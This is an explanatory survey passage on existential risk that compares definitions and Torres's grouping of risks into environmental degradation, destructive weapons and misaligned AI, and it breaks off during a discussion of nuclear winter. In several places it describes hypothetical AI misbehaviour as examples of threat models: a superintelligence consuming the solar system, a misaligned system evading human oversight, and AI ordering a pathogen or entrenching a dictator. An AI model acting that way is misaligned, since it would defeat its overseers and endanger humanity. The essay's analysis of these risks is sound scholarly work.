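# Existential Risks Grouped by Source: Environmental Degradation, Weapons and Advanced AI, and How They Interact

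## What existential risk means

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or survive but permanently lose most of its potential. The candidates researchers discuss most are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control, along with natural hazards such as asteroids and very large volcanic eruptions. Surveys often group these dangers by source. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, for example, names three classes: environmental degradation, the spread of destructive weapons, and misaligned superhuman AI. Whether that grouping is sound, and how much the classes affect one another, depends partly on what counts as existential.

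### The definitions

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a risk existential if it threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can get over. A genocide is local, but terminal for the people it destroys. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but, in Bostrom's word, endurable, since humanity can recover from the damage or find ways to live with it.

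Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the core of this but added that the extinction has to be premature and that the lost potential has to be for "desirable future development". The first qualifier is easy to justify, because humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that only an early end can therefore be the catastrophe.

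"Desirable" is harder to interpret because it ties the definition to somebody's values. Bostrom judges it by technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. If humanity survives but never reaches that level, Bostrom calls the outcome permanent stagnation, even if progress levels off somewhat above where it is today. A peaceful and comfortable world that stopped developing would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, though many people would not call it one. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports the criticism that Bostrom's picture of a good future draws heavily on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and that most people alive today would probably not share it.

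The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where existential risks are "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This leaves open what that potential consists of. It could be destroyed by extinction, by an unrecoverable collapse in which people survive but civilisation never comes back, or by an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. Ord uses "humanity" loosely. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that the definition leaves room for the value of the environment, other animals and any successors to *Homo sapiens*.

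Disagreement over which futures are desirable matters less than it might seem when comparing environmental damage, weapons and AI, since most of the scenarios in question end in extinction or collapse. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) observe that every mainstream ethical theory seems to treat causing human extinction as a profound wrong, though most give it less weight than utilitarianism does.

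### Catastrophes that humanity survives

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, which humanity may survive and recover from. There is no agreed minimum for that harm, but ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two proposals. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested that a disaster qualifies if it kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars in damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes reports on such risks, sets the threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

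Neither figure marks the point where a catastrophe becomes existential, because no death toll short of everyone is enough by itself. In a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. One modelling team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that more than 5 billion people could die; another expects less soot and milder effects. If the higher estimate is right, about 3 billion people would survive, and whether the war was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether civilisation recovered. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt over a few centuries, the war would be the worst event in history but not an existential catastrophe. It would be one if they sank to subsistence farming and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerged, which is one of the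 cases on Greaves's list.

Whether civilisation would recover after a nuclear war is an open question. Bostrom thought one might expect civilisation to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain what would prevent recovery. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly but would leave the world much less able to respond to other threats. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a worldwide dictatorship took power could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had taken place. Survivors of a nuclear war might likewise be unable to tell whether the collapse was permanent.

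The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that human extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw it between the two wars, because all later human history would depend on the surviving 1%. Bostrom estimated how many future lives are at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there could be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Lowering the probability of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save a hundred million (10^8) lives in expectation.

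The arithmetic is fine, but it rests on the disputed assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across lives, and that it makes no difference whether a person already exists. The last assumption may fail on person-affecting views in ethics, under which the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people. Beard and Torres note that one can also treat the size of the result as a reason to distrust the reasoning that led to it. Readers who don't care about the sum lose little, since the distinction between catastrophe and existential catastrophe doesn't depend on it. Societies learned to cope with fires, epidemics and wars largely by going through them and correcting their mistakes, but an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt.

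The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in *Calamity Theory* makes the opposite criticism, that Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. This is a fair warning about emphasis, but Bostrom did write that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. A war that kills billions is worth preventing even if it is not classed as an existential risk.

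### Hazards, dual-use technology and misaligned AI

Disaster researchers break risk down into the hazard (the harmful event), the vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and the exposure (the people and systems in its reach). In the nuclear example, the hazard is several years of dimmed sunlight, the vulnerability is a food supply that depends on each year's harvest, and the exposure is everyone who eats from that supply, including people in countries that took no part in the war. Governments could lower the risk by dismantling warheads or by storing more food. Beard and Torres write that the scientists who first raised the alarm about such dangers focused mostly on hazards, and often opposed measures such as civil defence and famine relief. They doubted that these would work, and feared that a sense of protection would weaken the effort to prevent the disaster. More recent research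 gives much more attention to vulnerability and exposure.

Dual-use technology is technology that serves both beneficial and destructive ends. Beard and Torres give the example of gene editing, which could perhaps halt or even reverse ageing, but could also help someone build a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. People can also discover dangerous knowledge without seeking it. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, looking for a contraceptive virus to control mice, produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but some suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had quickly published their work in the open literature.

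Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In an early illustration by Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine does this because its instruction leaves out nearly everything the person cared about, not because it bears any malice. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a less fanciful version, in which a highly capable system that is not fully aligned treats human oversight as an obstacle and gets around it.

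A misaligned AI system can cause a catastrophe only if it is powerful enough. Bostrom assumes that the mathematical machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to kill everyone, but a misaligned program that can only recommend films would be a nuisance. Misuse is a different problem because the system does what its user intends, as when an army uses AI to design new weapons.

### Why the probabilities are judgements

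Most existential risks have no record of frequent past events like the one that lets insurers price house fires. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives three reasons why robust probabilities are so hard to obtain.

Some of the events are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate. Estimates of how often a volcano erupts on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million. Other developments have no precedent. Nobody has seen what a superhuman AI system does, or what follows the worldwide release of a pathogen designed to kill, so the estimates rest mainly on the subjective judgement of experts. Several risks or trends may also act together, and such scenarios are so complex that it is hard to assign them any likelihood. This difficulty applies to any claim about how environmental damage, weapons and AI affect one another.

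"Probability" in this field means roughly how strongly a reasonable person would believe something given the available evidence. Bostrom compares this to an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. He counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk by the same logic, because there was some concern at the time that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the people who had to decide did not know it yet.

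Estimates of very small probabilities are also hard to trust because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose a careful study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study contains a hidden flaw, in which case the disaster has a probability of one in a thousand. The possible flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability, a thousand times the study's figure. Bostrom concludes that this kind of doubt often dominates when a risk is improbable and its consequences are huge. Published estimates vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites figures from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million for the chance that one particle collider, the RHIC, would cause a catastrophe.

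Even in hindsight, it is hard to say how likely a catastrophe was. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) mentions a calculation that put the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, but adds that it is probably too early to say what the chances really were, and that we may never know.

The figures are still of some use. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord offers his own only to show the right order of magnitude. If you read them this way, you can learn something about what an expert believes from a gap between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2,000, but probably not from one between 1 in 20 and 1 in 30.

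### From single dangers to long lists

Researchers came to the subject one danger at a time, starting with nuclear weapons. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and ten years later Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Environmental worries grew over the same period, with Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, and then in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, which used computer models of the world's population, consumption and environmental damage. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sun. According to Beard and Bronson, this made it easier to believe that smoke from burning cities could have a similar effect. Carl Sagan and four colleagues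 made this hypothesis, known as nuclear winter, famous a few years later.

Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which listed nanotechnology, nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence, engineered viruses, asteroids, runaway warming and "something unforeseen" together. The *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock, which has since 1947 represented how close humanity is to destroying itself, broadened in a similar way. It began with nuclear weapons, and the *Bulletin* formally added climate change in 2007. Beard and Bronson report that disruptive technologies have since become its third factor, which brings the clock close to Torres's three classes.

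## Grouping the risks by source

### Torres's Great Challenges framework

Torres (2018) sets out the three classes, called the Great Challenges, in *Facing disaster*, a survey article for a special issue of the journal *Foresight*. The first is environmental degradation, which includes climate change and global biodiversity loss. The second is the spread of unprecedented destructive power across society through emerging dual-use technologies. The third is the most extreme form of misaligned AI, in which algorithms with the wrong values outperform humans in every kind of thinking.

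Häggström and Rhodes (2019), who edited the special issue, describe the weapons class more simply in *Guest editorial*, as increasingly powerful weapons technologies that are becoming easier to get. The two descriptions cover slightly different things. Gene-editing equipment falls under Torres's wording before anyone has made a weapon with it. The American and Russian nuclear arsenals are weapons, but they are decades old and belong to two governments, so they are neither emerging nor spread across society. It is easiest to let the class cover both. Torres had earlier used nuclear technology as an example of dual use, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

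Torres claims that each of the three classes is "sufficient to cause a significant loss of expected value in the future". The expected value of the future is the average value of the ways it could go, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and a ruined one nothing. A 5% chance of ruin lowers the expected value from 100 to 95, and so does a setback that is certain to happen but removes only a twentieth of the value. A class can therefore fit Torres's description without being able to cause extinction, which makes the claim weaker than it may sound.

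This reading helps most with environmental degradation. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) described climate change and biodiversity loss as "context risks", whose most significant effects are on the dangers that other risks pose. On this view, drought and hunger would lead to more wars and terrorist attacks and leave the world less ready to stop a pandemic. If most of the damage happens this way, environmental degradation may greatly lower the expected value of the future, but it needs the other classes of risk to do so, so calling it "sufficient" overstates its independence.

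Torres also concludes that humanity must overcome all three challenges to survive and prosper in the coming centuries. A world that has stopped warming and dismantled its warheads could still lose control of a superhuman AI system. Torres adds a few other issues that could complicate work on all three. Häggström and Rhodes report that Torres wants people to understand and handle the classes jointly. That recommendation needs a separate argument, since one could accept the grouping and still study each class alone.

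In 2016, Torres divided existential risks by cause into dangers from nature, accidental by-products of industrial civilisation, and the misuse or abuse of dual-use technology. The 2018 survey has no class for nature and a separate one for AI. It has no class for nature because it deals with the greatest dangers of this century, and Häggström and Rhodes write that research has tended to confirm that human-made risks overshadow natural ones over a century. The separate class for AI fits an argument in the 2016 paper that a superintelligent machine is an agent and should not be classified as a tool.

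Torres has since become a critic of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, in essays including "Against Longtermism" (2021) and "Longtermism Poses a Real Threat to Humanity" (2023). This change affects Torres's defense of the framework more than the framework itself. Longtermists often argue from the expected value of the future, which a critic might not want to rely on heavily. But someone who gives no weight to distant generations still has reason to fear a nuclear war or an engineered plague, and can still group those dangers by source.

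### Other ways to draw up the list

Source is only one way to group existential risks. Aird's *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms* distinguishes it from the type of catastrophe that results, such as extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and from the path that leads to it.

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks by result into four categories. A bang is a fairly sudden disaster that causes extinction. In a crunch, humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a civilisation with abilities far beyond present human ones. In a shriek, posthumanity develops in a narrow and undesirable form. In a whimper, it develops and then gradually loses what people value. Bostrom later replaced these names with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination.

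Sorting risks by result puts risks from the same source in different categories. In the 2002 paper, a badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humanity is a bang, while a flawed one that builds a poor sort of future is a shriek. Runaway warming is a bang, but ecological destruction is a crunch. This sorting suits a philosopher comparing how bad the outcomes are, but a government deciding what to regulate would have to look for AI in two categories.

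Most of the other well-known lists group risks at least partly by origin. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, places its risks under four headings. Ord's *The Precipice* has a chapter each on natural, anthropogenic (human-caused) and future risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh separates exogenous threats, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, from endogenous ones, which human activity causes or closely affects.

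| List | What it goes by | Classes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Outcome | Bangs, crunches, shrieks, whimpers | Catastrophes from which humanity recovers |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Partly time, partly origin | Current (climate, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, pandemic, collapse of global systems); exogenic (asteroid, supervolcano); emerging (synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, unknown consequences); global policy (bad global governance) | Risks with limited impact, risks with no remedy, and risks that another entry covers |
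| Torres, 2018 | The human activity or technology behind the danger | Environmental degradation; destructive dual-use technology; misaligned superhuman AI | Natural hazards; no separate class for tyranny or physics accidents |
| Ord, 2020 | Natural or human origin, then time | Natural (asteroids, supervolcanoes, stellar explosions); anthropogenic (nuclear war, climate, other environmental damage); future (pandemics, AI, dystopia, others) | Catastrophes from which humanity recovers |
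| ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025 | Degree of human involvement | Exogenous; endogenous (environment, biological agents, nuclear war, AI, physics experiments and unknown technologies) | Dystopias and other existential catastrophes short of extinction |

Two of these lists classify risks largely by when they arose. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses almost the same division as Ord, with supervolcanic eruptions as natural, nuclear conflict as anthropogenic and misaligned superintelligence as emerging. But AI systems and warheads are both human products, so this division separates them only by which arrived earlier. Classes of this kind go out of date. Pamlin and Armstrong called synthetic biology and AI emerging in 2015, but that label stops being accurate at some point once a technology is in wide use. Torres's classes hold up better, though one of them also uses the word "emerging".

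Each author left out risks that didn't fit the purpose of the list. Pamlin and Armstrong wanted to promote action, so they left out nearby gamma-ray bursts, which nobody can do anything useful about. ÓhÉigeartaigh included such bursts because the review covers what could kill everyone, whether or not anyone can stop it, but left out dystopias because people survive them.

Population growth is a more awkward omission. Pamlin and Armstrong leave it out because they see it as contributing to climate change and ecological catastrophe but having no direct large-scale impact of its own. According to Häggström and Rhodes, Karin Kuhlemann, writing in the same issue of *Foresight* as Torres's survey, puts overpopulation at the core of the slow, "unsexy" risks that more dramatic scenarios draw attention away from. Both sides could be right about the facts, but they disagree about how far back in a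 chain of causes to look for the source.

### Three meanings of "source"

Suppose a faulty radar reports incoming missiles, and a government launches its own nuclear missiles in response. The source of the catastrophe could be the process that started it (the false alarm), the instrument (the nuclear missiles), or the responsible agent (the government that gave the order). All three answers are correct, and each suggests a different remedy: better radar, fewer missiles, or a rule against launching on a warning.

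Each of Torres's classes uses one meaning of "source". Environmental degradation is a process. Nobody uses global warming as a tool, and the responsible agent is hard to name because billions of people contribute, some far more than others. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the criticism that blaming "humanity" as a whole hides this inequality, since practices linked to the richer countries of the Global North have done a disproportionate share of the damage.

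The weapons class groups risks by the instrument that could cause the harm. It includes a warhead regardless of who owns it, and an engineered virus whether a terrorist releases it or a careless researcher lets it escape.

The list includes misaligned AI as an agent, in the sense used in Torres's 2016 paper. Torres defines an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool as any technology an agent could use to achieve its ends. A catastrophe from advanced technology requires both an agent and a tool. Torres imagines one world with many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who almost never resort to violence, and another with a single such technology and a warlike population. Torres expects the second world to destroy itself sooner, although counting only the tools would make the first seem more dangerous.

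The paper lists five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose: superintelligent machines, individuals or groups with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Fewer people would want extinction than it might seem, because they would have to want everyone else dead and also be willing to die themselves. Most states and political terrorists want to rule or change the world, so they don't want it destroyed. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, planned for its own members to survive.

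Accidents don't require such a motive, and Torres thinks that far more agents could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. Torres imagines perhaps hundreds of millions of hobbyists handling dangerous microbes by the middle of the century. That number looks much too high as a forecast, but the argument would work with a small fraction of it. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, also allows for one or two exceptions to the rule that a tool needs an agent. A missile system that fired purely because of a malfunction would seem to be one.

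Torres classes a narrow AI system as a tool, and one with human-level intelligence or more as an agent with its own goals. This threshold is probably too simple. A program can plan and carry out a long task with little supervision and still be worse than a person at many other things, so agency may emerge gradually, and before general intelligence does.

The three classes are bound to overlap because each uses a different meaning of "source". Torres writes that a superintelligence poses no direct threat by itself and becomes dangerous when it has tools such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology or nanotechnology. In such a catastrophe, the agent belongs to the AI class and the instrument to the weapons class. The AI class can also overlap with the environmental one. In one scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, a misaligned system modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is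 indifferent to human survival, and people die because the planet no longer supports them.

Other groupings of this type have the same fault. *Human Proof Our Global Governance System* cites the astronomer Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour* (2003), whose subtitle names terror, error and environmental disaster. Terror and error differ in intent, while environmental disaster is a kind of event, and many environmental disasters are also errors.

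Assigning catastrophes to classes in a fixed order prevents double counting. A catastrophe belongs to the AI class if a misaligned AI system caused it. If not, it belongs to the weapons class if somebody used or mishandled a destructive technology, and otherwise to the environmental class if the harm came from damage to nature. The order is arbitrary, but it affects the totals. A plague released by a rogue AI system would count toward the risk from AI under this order, but toward the risk from weapons if that class came first.

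### Hard cases

Under this rule, nuclear winter belongs with weapons because the instrument is a nuclear arsenal, even though the deaths come from environmental harms. The agent may never have intended the winter. Torres imagines a rogue state that wants regional or global power and must guess how many missiles will force other governments to submit without causing a winter that kills everyone. The weapons label obscures the remedy, however. Häggström and Rhodes describe a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues on alternative foods for survivors of any catastrophe that blocks the sun for a long time. Those foods would be as useful after a very large volcanic eruption as after a war.

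An engineered pandemic also belongs with weapons, provided the class includes accidents, but the label fits badly when the researchers were not trying to make a weapon. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. They feared that such bacteria would resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If some escaped, they would cause both a deadly infection and an ecological invasion. Torres's original wording about destructive capabilities and dual-use technology covers this case better than "weapons" does.

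The lists disagree most about a natural pandemic that travels by air. Torres's 2016 paper puts pandemics under natural risks, which have no direct link to human activity. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts even natural pandemics as endogenous, because their spread depends largely on contact among people and between people and their environment. Pamlin and Armstrong list pandemics under current risks, and Ord discusses them under future risks. A natural virus can depend on human transport to cause the most harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought their diseases across the Atlantic.

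Such a pandemic does not clearly fit any of Torres's 2018 classes. It could come under environmental degradation if, say, forest clearance had brought people into contact with the animal that carried the virus. Otherwise its origin is natural, it involves no instrument in Torres's sense, and nobody is responsible except in the weak sense that passengers spread the virus by flying. The omission matters less in a list of existential risks than it would in a list of global catastrophic risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that gives a plausible path from a natural pandemic alone to extinction.

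Failed geoengineering is harder to place. A government might spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, only to disrupt rainfall so badly that harvests fail on several continents. In deciding whether to spray, the government faces the dilemma Baum (2014) describes in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*. It can use a beneficial technology and risk a catastrophic failure, or go without it and bear the problem it would have solved. Baum's historical examples include the first nuclear weapon test.

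The case fits neither class well. It could go under environmental degradation, because the harm reaches people through a damaged climate, but the rest of that class consists of unintended side effects, and here a government changed the climate deliberately. The order of precedence would put it in the weapons class as a mishandled technology, but that groups a relief effort with nerve gas. The weapons class is perhaps better for prevention, because preventing the harm would have required a rule about who may use a powerful technology and when.

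The class of an attack involving AI depends on who is acting. If a terrorist group designs a pathogen with the help of an obedient AI system, the agents are human and the AI is a tool, so the attack belongs to the weapons class. It would belong to the AI class if a misaligned system ordered the same pathogen from a laboratory itself. Torres's definition makes this distinction clear because it covers only AI with the wrong values and superhuman ability.

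Other authors use "AI risk" more broadly. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists three paths from AI to global catastrophe: loss of control, AI as an aid to warfare, and AI that advances dangerous science faster than people can understand or govern it. The six risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and environmental risk. Used this way, the AI category includes parts of the weapons and environmental categories. Two experts who agree about every scenario could therefore give very different estimates of "the risk from AI" if only one of them counts terrorists' use of AI.

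The framework leaves out asteroids, which is reasonable for a survey of this century's greatest dangers. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites odds of 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century. However, as Ord discusses, a spacecraft able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, turning a natural hazard into a weapon.

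Permanent tyranny is a more serious gap, since an unrecoverable dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. Torres took it seriously in a 2016 paper, which describes a state like North Korea that comes to rule the world until the planet is uninhabitable, and a benevolent world government that a demagogue takes over from within. Either could happen without an ecological disaster or a misaligned machine. If a tyrant needed terrible weapons to win power, the weapons class would cover the conquest, but the outcome is existential because the regime never ends. Surveillance or obedient AI might make the regime permanent. An AI system that keeps a dictator in power as instructed is misaligned with nearly everyone's interests but not with its user's goals, so it falls outside the AI class. Pamlin and Armstrong avoid this problem by giving bad global governance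 its own heading.

The three classes therefore overlap and do not cover every risk. The overlaps are manageable if everyone who compares figures uses the same stated rule for handling them. The gaps matter more, because a reader who takes the Great Challenges for a complete list will overlook a kind of catastrophe that the standard definitions include.

### What the grouping does well

The World Academy of Art and Science, an international body of scholars, has compiled a chart of 37 reports and 11 books that each cover several existential risks. According to the academy's *Risk Landscape Chart*, the top-ranked risks differ from one report to the next, leaving readers unsure which are most urgent. Grouping the risks into three classes does not settle the ranking, but it has some value because most people can remember three classes and few could remember Pamlin and Armstrong's list of twelve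 risks.

Torres's grouping also ensures that slow damage is included. Häggström and Rhodes observe that many of the scenarios in their special issue are extreme, fast and somewhat like science fiction. Ranking risks by how dramatic they are would put soil erosion and species loss at the bottom. Environmental degradation and superintelligence have equal standing in the Great Challenges, although this is not evidence that they are equally risky.

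The classes match much of the existing expertise and many existing institutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research on warming, the Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and use of germ weapons, and arms-control treaties have limited nuclear arsenals. Researchers divide in a similar way. In the *Foresight* issue, the three papers after James Miller's contribution form a cluster on AI, by people who study how intelligent machines might fail or what goals they might have. A reader can therefore tell from the class whom to ask whether a warming scenario is plausible or whether an AI safeguard would work.

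This fit is closest when a danger stays within one class. Assessing nuclear winter, for example, requires both people who negotiate limits on warheads and people who model smoke in the atmosphere, and these are different groups. Researchers have tried to bring such groups together. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces a collection of papers that grew largely out of the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, whose organisers came from several disciplines. More recently, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* describes the risks it covers, including climate change and biodiversity collapse, as deeply interconnected.

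The weapons class matches existing institutions least well, because it combines nuclear and biological weapons, which governments control by different means. Inspectors can count missiles, and making the material for a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial plant. A pathogen can multiply from a sample too small to see, and the equipment for altering one is often what hospitals and universities use to develop medicines. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats nuclear war and biological agents separately, which is more useful for drafting a treaty or an inspection regime.

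## How much risk each source carries on its own

The direct risk from a class is the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe without help from another class. Judging this risk requires tracing a path from the first event, such as a war or a rise in temperature, to an outcome from which humanity never recovers, and assessing the evidence for each step. For environmental degradation and nuclear war, there is good evidence for the early steps but very little for the last one. For misaligned AI, experts disagree about whether a superhuman system will take control of the world against everyone's wishes, but if one did, it is fairly easy to see why people might never regain control.

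### Environmental degradation

The most studied path begins with greenhouse gases, which warm the planet. The warming damages harvests and makes some regions dangerously hot, and societies under that strain might break down. The breakdown would be an existential catastrophe only if it were worldwide and permanent.

The amount of warming that a given quantity of emissions will cause is uncertain. Climate scientists express this through climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate of 3 °C and likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, but also give an 18% probability that it is above 4.5 °C. When they wrote, the world was on course to be 2.1 to 3.9 °C warmer by 2100. They call warming of 3 °C or more extreme climate change, and complain that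 researchers have concentrated on milder cases. They blame this partly on the Paris Agreement, with its targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, and partly on climate scientists' reluctance to sound alarmist.

Tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, could add to the warming. Crossing one can make it more likely that the world crosses another. In one model that Kemp and colleagues cite, the West Antarctic ice sheet starts an irreversible decline at about 2 °C of warming. Most of the ice in East Antarctica remains until warming reaches 6 to 9 °C, but its loss would slowly raise the sea by more than 40 metres. In the most alarming simulations, the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean might break up at very high levels of carbon dioxide, which would add another 8 °C. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the level as 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's,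 and notes that the modellers report substantial uncertainty.

The effects on people would be severe long before that. Four regions grow 87% of the world's maize, and the chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% a year at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. With fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. These figures make famine, migration and a great many deaths plausible, but they aren't evidence that people in cooler places would die as well or that the survivors could never rebuild.

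Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to fear that climate change could lead to a global catastrophe. It played a part in the fall of some past societies and in all five great mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain so many systems at once that they fail together, as happened in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It could also leave humanity unable to recover from a separate cataclysm, such as a nuclear war. The points about war and recovery concern warming's effect on other dangers, so they add little to the direct risk.

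The historical argument is weaker than it looks. The societies that collapsed were regional, and people elsewhere survived. Kemp and colleagues themselves advise care in drawing lessons from premodern cases. The mass extinctions were global, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some of the stresses behind them built up over thousands of years, and the species that died out, unlike humans, could not store grain or breed hardier crops. The risk of simultaneous harvest failures is a better argument. A country that loses its harvest can normally buy food abroad, but not if the main exporters lose theirs in the same year and ban exports. That could cause a terrible famine, though it would still fall short of a permanent collapse.

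Other kinds of environmental damage have an even less certain path to existential catastrophe. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza (2018) review the planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on environmental change beyond which civilisation might be in danger. They judge six kinds of damage unlikely to be existential, including chemical pollution, the conversion of wild land to farms, and the loss of biodiversity. Plants in small experimental plots grow less when there are fewer species, but the number of species in any one place often holds steady because arrivals from elsewhere replace the ones that vanish. Losing 90% of the world's species might be apocalyptic, but nobody forecasts that. Losing half is plausible, but Kareiva and Carranza cannot find a mechanism by which it would end civilisation.

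Kareiva and Carranza regard climate change, the disruption of fresh water and the acidification of the oceans as existential risks because the harm is delayed and feedback can make it worse. The London smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, and Britain quickly passed pollution controls because the harm was immediate and obvious. Carbon dioxide does most of its harm long after its release, so there is less pressure to act, and some of the warming it causes releases more carbon dioxide from soils and forests. However, they use "existential" for anything that ends civilisation as we know it, even in a single region, and a regional collapse would not be existential in Bostrom's or Ord's sense.

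These two papers therefore contradict Ord less than one might expect. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that both Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Kemp and colleagues don't offer a higher probability. They say that researchers have neglected the worst cases, and they define an "extinction threat" as a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction. Climate change could meet that definition even if its direct risk were close to zero. They also argue that under deep uncertainty it makes sense to rank policies by their worst outcomes. That may be a good rule for choosing policies, but it isn't evidence that the worst outcome is likely. The direct risk looks small on present evidence, and the main reason to doubt this is that few people have studied warming of 4 °C or more.

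### Nuclear war

Blast and fallout would kill mostly in and around the countries at war, so a worldwide catastrophe would come from nuclear winter. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the famine after an American–Russian war could kill more than 5 billion people. Xia and colleagues simulated how six wars, each producing between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot, would affect major crops and ocean fisheries. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, surface temperatures fell by 1 to 16 °C, and the effects could last a decade or more.

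The 150 million tonnes would come from a full war between the United States and Russia. A war between India and Pakistan would produce the smaller amounts in the range, up to 47 million tonnes. Xia and colleagues estimate that such a war could still kill more than 2 billion people, because soot that reaches the upper atmosphere spreads around the globe.

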